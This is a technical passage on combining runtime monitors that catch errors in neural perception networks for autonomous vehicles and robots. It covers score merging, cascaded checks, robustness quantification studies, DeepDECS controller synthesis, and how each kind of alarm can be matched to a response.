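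Requiring both monitors to reject gives almost no false alarms in the invented case, but it misses 93 percent of errors because the monitors rarely reject the same ones. This rule works better when two monitors detect the same errors but raise false alarms for different reasons. For example, a camera and a lidar scanner may both reveal a missed pedestrian, while glare affects only the camera.

### Merging the scores

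Merging the two monitors' scores, for example by averaging an input's rank under each, preserves information about how suspicious the input is that would be lost by combining only their verdicts. At runtime, the monitor can compute each rank as a percentile among stored scores from correct outputs, with higher percentiles being more suspicious.

Suppose the two scores are independent on correct outputs and the designer allows 3 percent false alarms. The either rule can then reject inputs above the 98.5th percentile on either score, while a rule that averages the two percentiles can reject inputs whose average is above about 88. The either rule accepts an input at the 95th percentile on both scores, but the averaging rule rejects it. Averaging can therefore catch errors that score only moderately high on both monitors.

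Averaging the scores can also miss an error for which only one monitor gives strong evidence. An input with the highest possible novelty score and a boundary score at the 40th percentile has an average of 70, so the system accepts it. The system would reject the most novel input only if its boundary score was also in roughly the top quarter. This is a serious weakness on the road, where a network may be most confident about an object it has no class for.

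A designer can also combine scores by multiplying them or by training a small model on labelled errors. ViM, for example, merges a feature distance with the logits. A trained combination can learn to raise an alarm on a very high novelty score alone, but only if its training data contain such cases.

### Cheap checks first

Some monitors are too slow to run on every frame, so the system can run a fast check first and use the slow monitor only on doubtful inputs.

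Running the faster test first works particularly well when both tests prove the same property. A valid proof from either method is enough, so if a Lipschitz test certifies an image, bound propagation can be skipped with no loss of safety. On the digit network that Tobler and colleagues certified, the Lipschitz test passed 95.7 percent of images, which leaves 4.3 percent for the slower method. If the tests take 2 and 92 milliseconds, the fastest times Murray reports for them, the average is about 6 milliseconds per image.

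The average can hide delays, however, because doubtful frames often follow one another, for example while the car approaches a half-hidden sign. If the slow check takes 547 milliseconds, Murray's highest time for bound propagation, its result arrives more than five frames late at ten frames per second, and further doubtful frames have to wait. The safest rule is to treat a doubtful output as rejected until the proof arrives.

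Using a fast monitor to decide which inputs reach a slower one is riskier when the two detect different errors. If the system computes a feature density only for outputs with low softmax confidence, the density-based detector will never check a dog that the network confidently labels a truck. It would be better to run a confidence threshold and a quick distance test on every frame, and to reserve the slower methods for inputs that either one flags.

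### Density times margin

Detavernier and De Bock have tested merged scores systematically, but on tabular data rather than images. Their notion of robustness also differs from the robustness radius. Their paper *Robustness quantification* (2025) leaves the input unchanged and perturbs the model's learned probability distribution to measure how wrong that distribution could be before the prediction changes.

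Their models assign a joint probability P(c, f) to each combination of a class c and a list of features f. For the global version of the measure, suppose a share ε of the distribution is wrong and could have any other form. In the worst case, all of it belongs to the runner-up class c₂ with exactly the observed features. The predicted class ĉ stays ahead as long as

(1 − ε) P(ĉ, f) > (1 − ε) P(c₂, f) + ε.

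Writing Δ for P(ĉ, f) − P(c₂, f), the two sides are equal at ε = Δ/(1 + Δ). This value is the robustness of the prediction, and it ranks inputs in the same order as Δ. A joint probability is the probability of the features times the probability of the class given those features, so

Δ = P(f) × (P(ĉ | f) − P(c₂ | f)).

The global measure multiplies the density of the features, which is high when they are common, by the margin between the two most likely classes. It therefore combines a novelty score with a near-boundary score.

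The measure needs discrete features, so in the example with two Gaussians we divide the plane into squares with sides of 0.1. Δ is about 0.00076 at the familiar point (2, 0.3), 0.00004 at the near-boundary point (0.1, 0) and 2 × 10⁻²¹ at the novel point (2, 9). With a threshold of 0.0001, the monitor accepts the first point and rejects the other two. But at (−1.5, 0), where one point in 400 belongs to the other class, Δ is 0.0007, so the monitor would accept that error, as the separate monitors did.

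Multiplying the factors doesn't guarantee a good balance between them, because with many features P(f) can vary so much between inputs that it outweighs the margin. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the measures on 14 tabular datasets, for tasks such as predicting credit approval or heart disease. They scored each measure by the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over all rejection rates. With naive Bayes, a simple model that treats features as independent within each class, the global measure did worse than the model's own confidence on 12 of the 14 datasets. With generative forests, which are built from decision trees, it did better on 10.

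A local version perturbs the model's parameters instead of the whole distribution. It was the best of eight measures on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests. When the training set had only 50 examples, with a fifth of their feature values corrupted, it was best on 9 datasets with naive Bayes.

*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) extends the idea to models that give only class probabilities. Its measure depends on the ratio of the two highest probabilities, so the density cancels out. For a softmax network, this ratio is the exponential of the logit margin, so the measure ranks inputs exactly as the margin does. It is easy to compute for a perception network but would not help detect novel inputs.

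### How often the merged ranking won

To combine robustness with uncertainty, Detavernier and De Bock ranked all test cases by each score and took a weighted average of the two positions. If a case is 40th by uncertainty and 10th by robustness, equal weights give it an average of 25. They chose the weight separately for each dataset, using its training data.

In an earlier test with naive Bayes, *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) found that the merged ranking was best or a close second on most of 14 datasets. The 2026 tables contain 56 comparisons, covering 14 datasets, two types of model and two robustness measures. The merged ranking beat both single scores in 15 comparisons, tied with the better one in 26 and did worse than it in 15.

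Many ties occurred because the chosen weight was 0 or 1, so the "merged" ranking was one of the two originals. This happened in 23 of the 28 comparisons with generative forests. In these cases the method chose one monitor instead of combining them, and it sometimes chose the wrong one. The largest gain over the better single score was 1.5 percentage points of average accuracy, and the largest loss was 4.5 points.

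An average over all rejection rates can understate a gain at the rates a system would use. In the 2025 test on breast cancer data, merging the scores raised this average only from 99.68 to 99.78 percent. But when the model rejected a tenth of the cases, the merged ranking left fewer than half as many errors among the accepted predictions as the uncertainty score did.

These results support testing a combination, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on camera images. Detavernier and De Bock did not test neural perception and leave image classification to future work. Their method also has to learn the weight, which would be harder for a deep network that makes hardly any errors on its training images. A designer would need a separate set of labelled images to choose the weight and another to test the result.

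### Joined monitors on images

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues combined their Gaussian intervals with the box monitor's clustering and tested the result on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

The two-neuron example shows why this could help. A single set of intervals accepts the point (0.58, 0.56). If the monitor computes intervals for each pair of training images separately, the interval for the nearer pair runs from 0.64 to 0.84 on the first neuron and excludes the point. Unlike a box, this interval also leaves some room around the training values.

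The combined monitor was not clearly better than a simpler alternative. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a multivariate Gaussian, which uses the covariances between neurons directly, detected more than the combined monitor in 6 of the 11 categories tested on CIFAR-10. Both parts of the combined monitor also read the same internal values, so it is still vulnerable to feature collapse.

In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the either rule added almost nothing on unaltered images. The three monitors together caught 48 percent of errors, while the box monitor alone would have caught about 47 percent if random rejections had been added to raise its false alarm rate to the same level.

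### Measuring each combination of results

A designer can measure how often the network is wrong after each combination of monitor results, rather than fix a rule for combining them in advance. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DeepDECS. Two checks, for example, give four combinations of pass and fail. For each combination, the method counts how often the network confuses each class with each other class on a representative test set. It then adds the resulting probabilities to a model of the whole system and searches for the controller with the best trade-offs.

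The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints while another moving object may cross its path. A small network takes five numbers, such as the object's relative position and speed, and predicts whether the two are on a collision course. The controller then decides whether to go or wait. It has to keep the probability of a collision-free journey at 90 percent or more without making the journey too slow.

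One of the two checks requires a calibrated confidence of at least 80 percent. In a test with 49,000 samples, the network was right on 95 percent of the samples that passed this check and 56 percent of those that failed. The table below gives the probability that the robot is really on a collision course, calculated from the published counts. The calculation uses the model's assumption that the robot is on a collision course 25 percent of the time when another object is nearby.

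| Network's prediction | Confidence check | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Pass | 2% |
| No collision | Fail | 10% |
| Collision | Fail | 46% |
| Collision | Pass | 82% |

Without the check, the controller would have only two estimates of the chance of a collision, 4 percent after a "no collision" prediction and 57 percent after a "collision" prediction. The check gives it finer estimates, so it can go ahead at 2 percent and perhaps wait at 10. An ordinary accept-or-reject monitor would reject both cases that fail the check, although one is much more dangerous than the other.

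The second check is a Lipschitz robustness certificate for an ℓ₂ distance of 0.05. Calinescu and colleagues built controllers with neither check, with each one alone and with both. The controllers with both checks came closest to the trade-offs possible with perfect perception, and those with neither were furthest away. This is direct evidence that adding a formal robustness check to a confidence threshold can help, although the network had five inputs rather than thousands of pixels.

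Calinescu and colleagues also proved that an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can ignore the check by responding the same way whether it passes or fails. Even a check that is usually wrong can be useful, because designers can see from the counts that the controller should rely on the network more when the check fails. The either rule lacks this protection, since a monitor that rejects outputs at random would add false alarms whether or not it caught anything useful.

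The theorem assumes that the measured probabilities are correct, which becomes harder to ensure as the number of checks grows. A network with four classes and three checks needs 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 counts. If a combination of check results occurs only 30 times in the test and the network is right every time, its true error rate for that combination could still be almost 10 percent. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using only a few checks, such as three or fewer.

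Their model also assumes that each time the robot looks again, the network's output is independent of its earlier errors. On a real road, a network that misreads a scene will often misread the next frame too, so waiting for another look may help less than the model predicts.

### When the measured rates no longer apply

The test data also have to resemble what the system encounters in use. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) illustrates this with a worked example that has no extra checks. At first, the network recognises 95 percent of collision courses, and the controller's modelled chance of avoiding a collision is 93.5 percent. After conditions change, the network recognises only 8 percent of collision courses, and the same controller's chance falls to 78.8 percent.

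They then simulated about 150,000 robot movements with a network trained on data from a very small part of the possible inputs. When the inputs came from the whole range, the robot avoided collisions 78.6 percent of the time. Replacing the network with random guesses raised this to 81.2 percent. Retraining the network and recalculating the controller as new data arrived raised it to 90.5 percent. But retraining requires finding out afterwards which predictions were wrong, so it cannot protect the robot from the first errors.

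A novelty alarm can warn that the measured rates may not apply. It is hard to include in the DeepDECS counts, because a test set that represents normal operation will contain few novel inputs, and those few may look nothing like the next novel input. It is safer to let the alarm override the controller's usual decision and trigger a fixed, cautious response.

### Which response fits which alarm

The total number of false alarms matters less if different alarms trigger different responses. In the invented example, the either rule raises about 2,110 false alarms an hour. If all of them caused emergency braking, the second monitor would be hard to justify. But if the robustness check only made the system report "vehicle" instead of "truck", about half of these false alarms would be nearly harmless.

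The table matches each kind of error with the monitor most likely to catch it and a response suggested by its cause.

| Cause of the error | Monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object close to a decision boundary | Softmax confidence, logit margin or ensemble | Use a broader class or take a closer look |
| Small deliberate change to the input | Robustness check | Discard the output and rely on another sensor |
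| Object from a new class | Density-based detector | Treat it as an unknown obstacle and keep clear |
| Bad weather or a faulty camera | Image-property check or density-based detector | Slow down, then clean up the image or switch sensor |
| Missed object | Second sensor or comparison with earlier frames | Assume the object is there until other evidence rules it out |
| Confident error on a familiar input | No reliable monitor within the network | Cross-check with an independent source |

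A softmax threshold is often enough for an object near the decision boundary, since robustness radii and logit margins rank most inputs similarly. A separate robustness check is easiest to justify if the designer needs a guarantee against small changes or expects attacks. A closer look can mean processing part of the scene at higher resolution. Ferreira and colleagues note that this may take too much time or energy to do continuously.

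The system should check for a novelty alarm before choosing how to respond to low confidence. If "car" and "truck" have similar scores on a familiar image, it makes sense to report "vehicle", but not if the object may be a fallen tree. A lidar scanner can still measure the object's position, so the self-driving car can avoid it without knowing what it is.

The system has more ways to recover when the image is bad. Ferreira and colleagues list methods that remove haze, water drops or sensor noise before the network runs again. These methods don't help with a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, because nothing is wrong with the image. A density-based detector may raise the same alarm in both cases, so a separate check of brightness and noise can help the system choose between cleaning the image and avoiding the object.

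Detecting missed objects requires evidence from outside the current output. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares detections from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible miss. Another monitor looks for objects that appear and disappear across successive frames. If a car detected a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, it can reasonably act as if the pedestrian is still there.

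Confident errors on familiar inputs are the hardest to detect, because the density, the margin and the ensemble's disagreement may all look normal. An independent sensor helps much more with errors about where something is than with errors about what it means. A lidar scan, for example, can confirm that a traffic sign exists but can't show whether the limit is 60 or 80. The car would need another source for the limit, such as a map, to catch that error.
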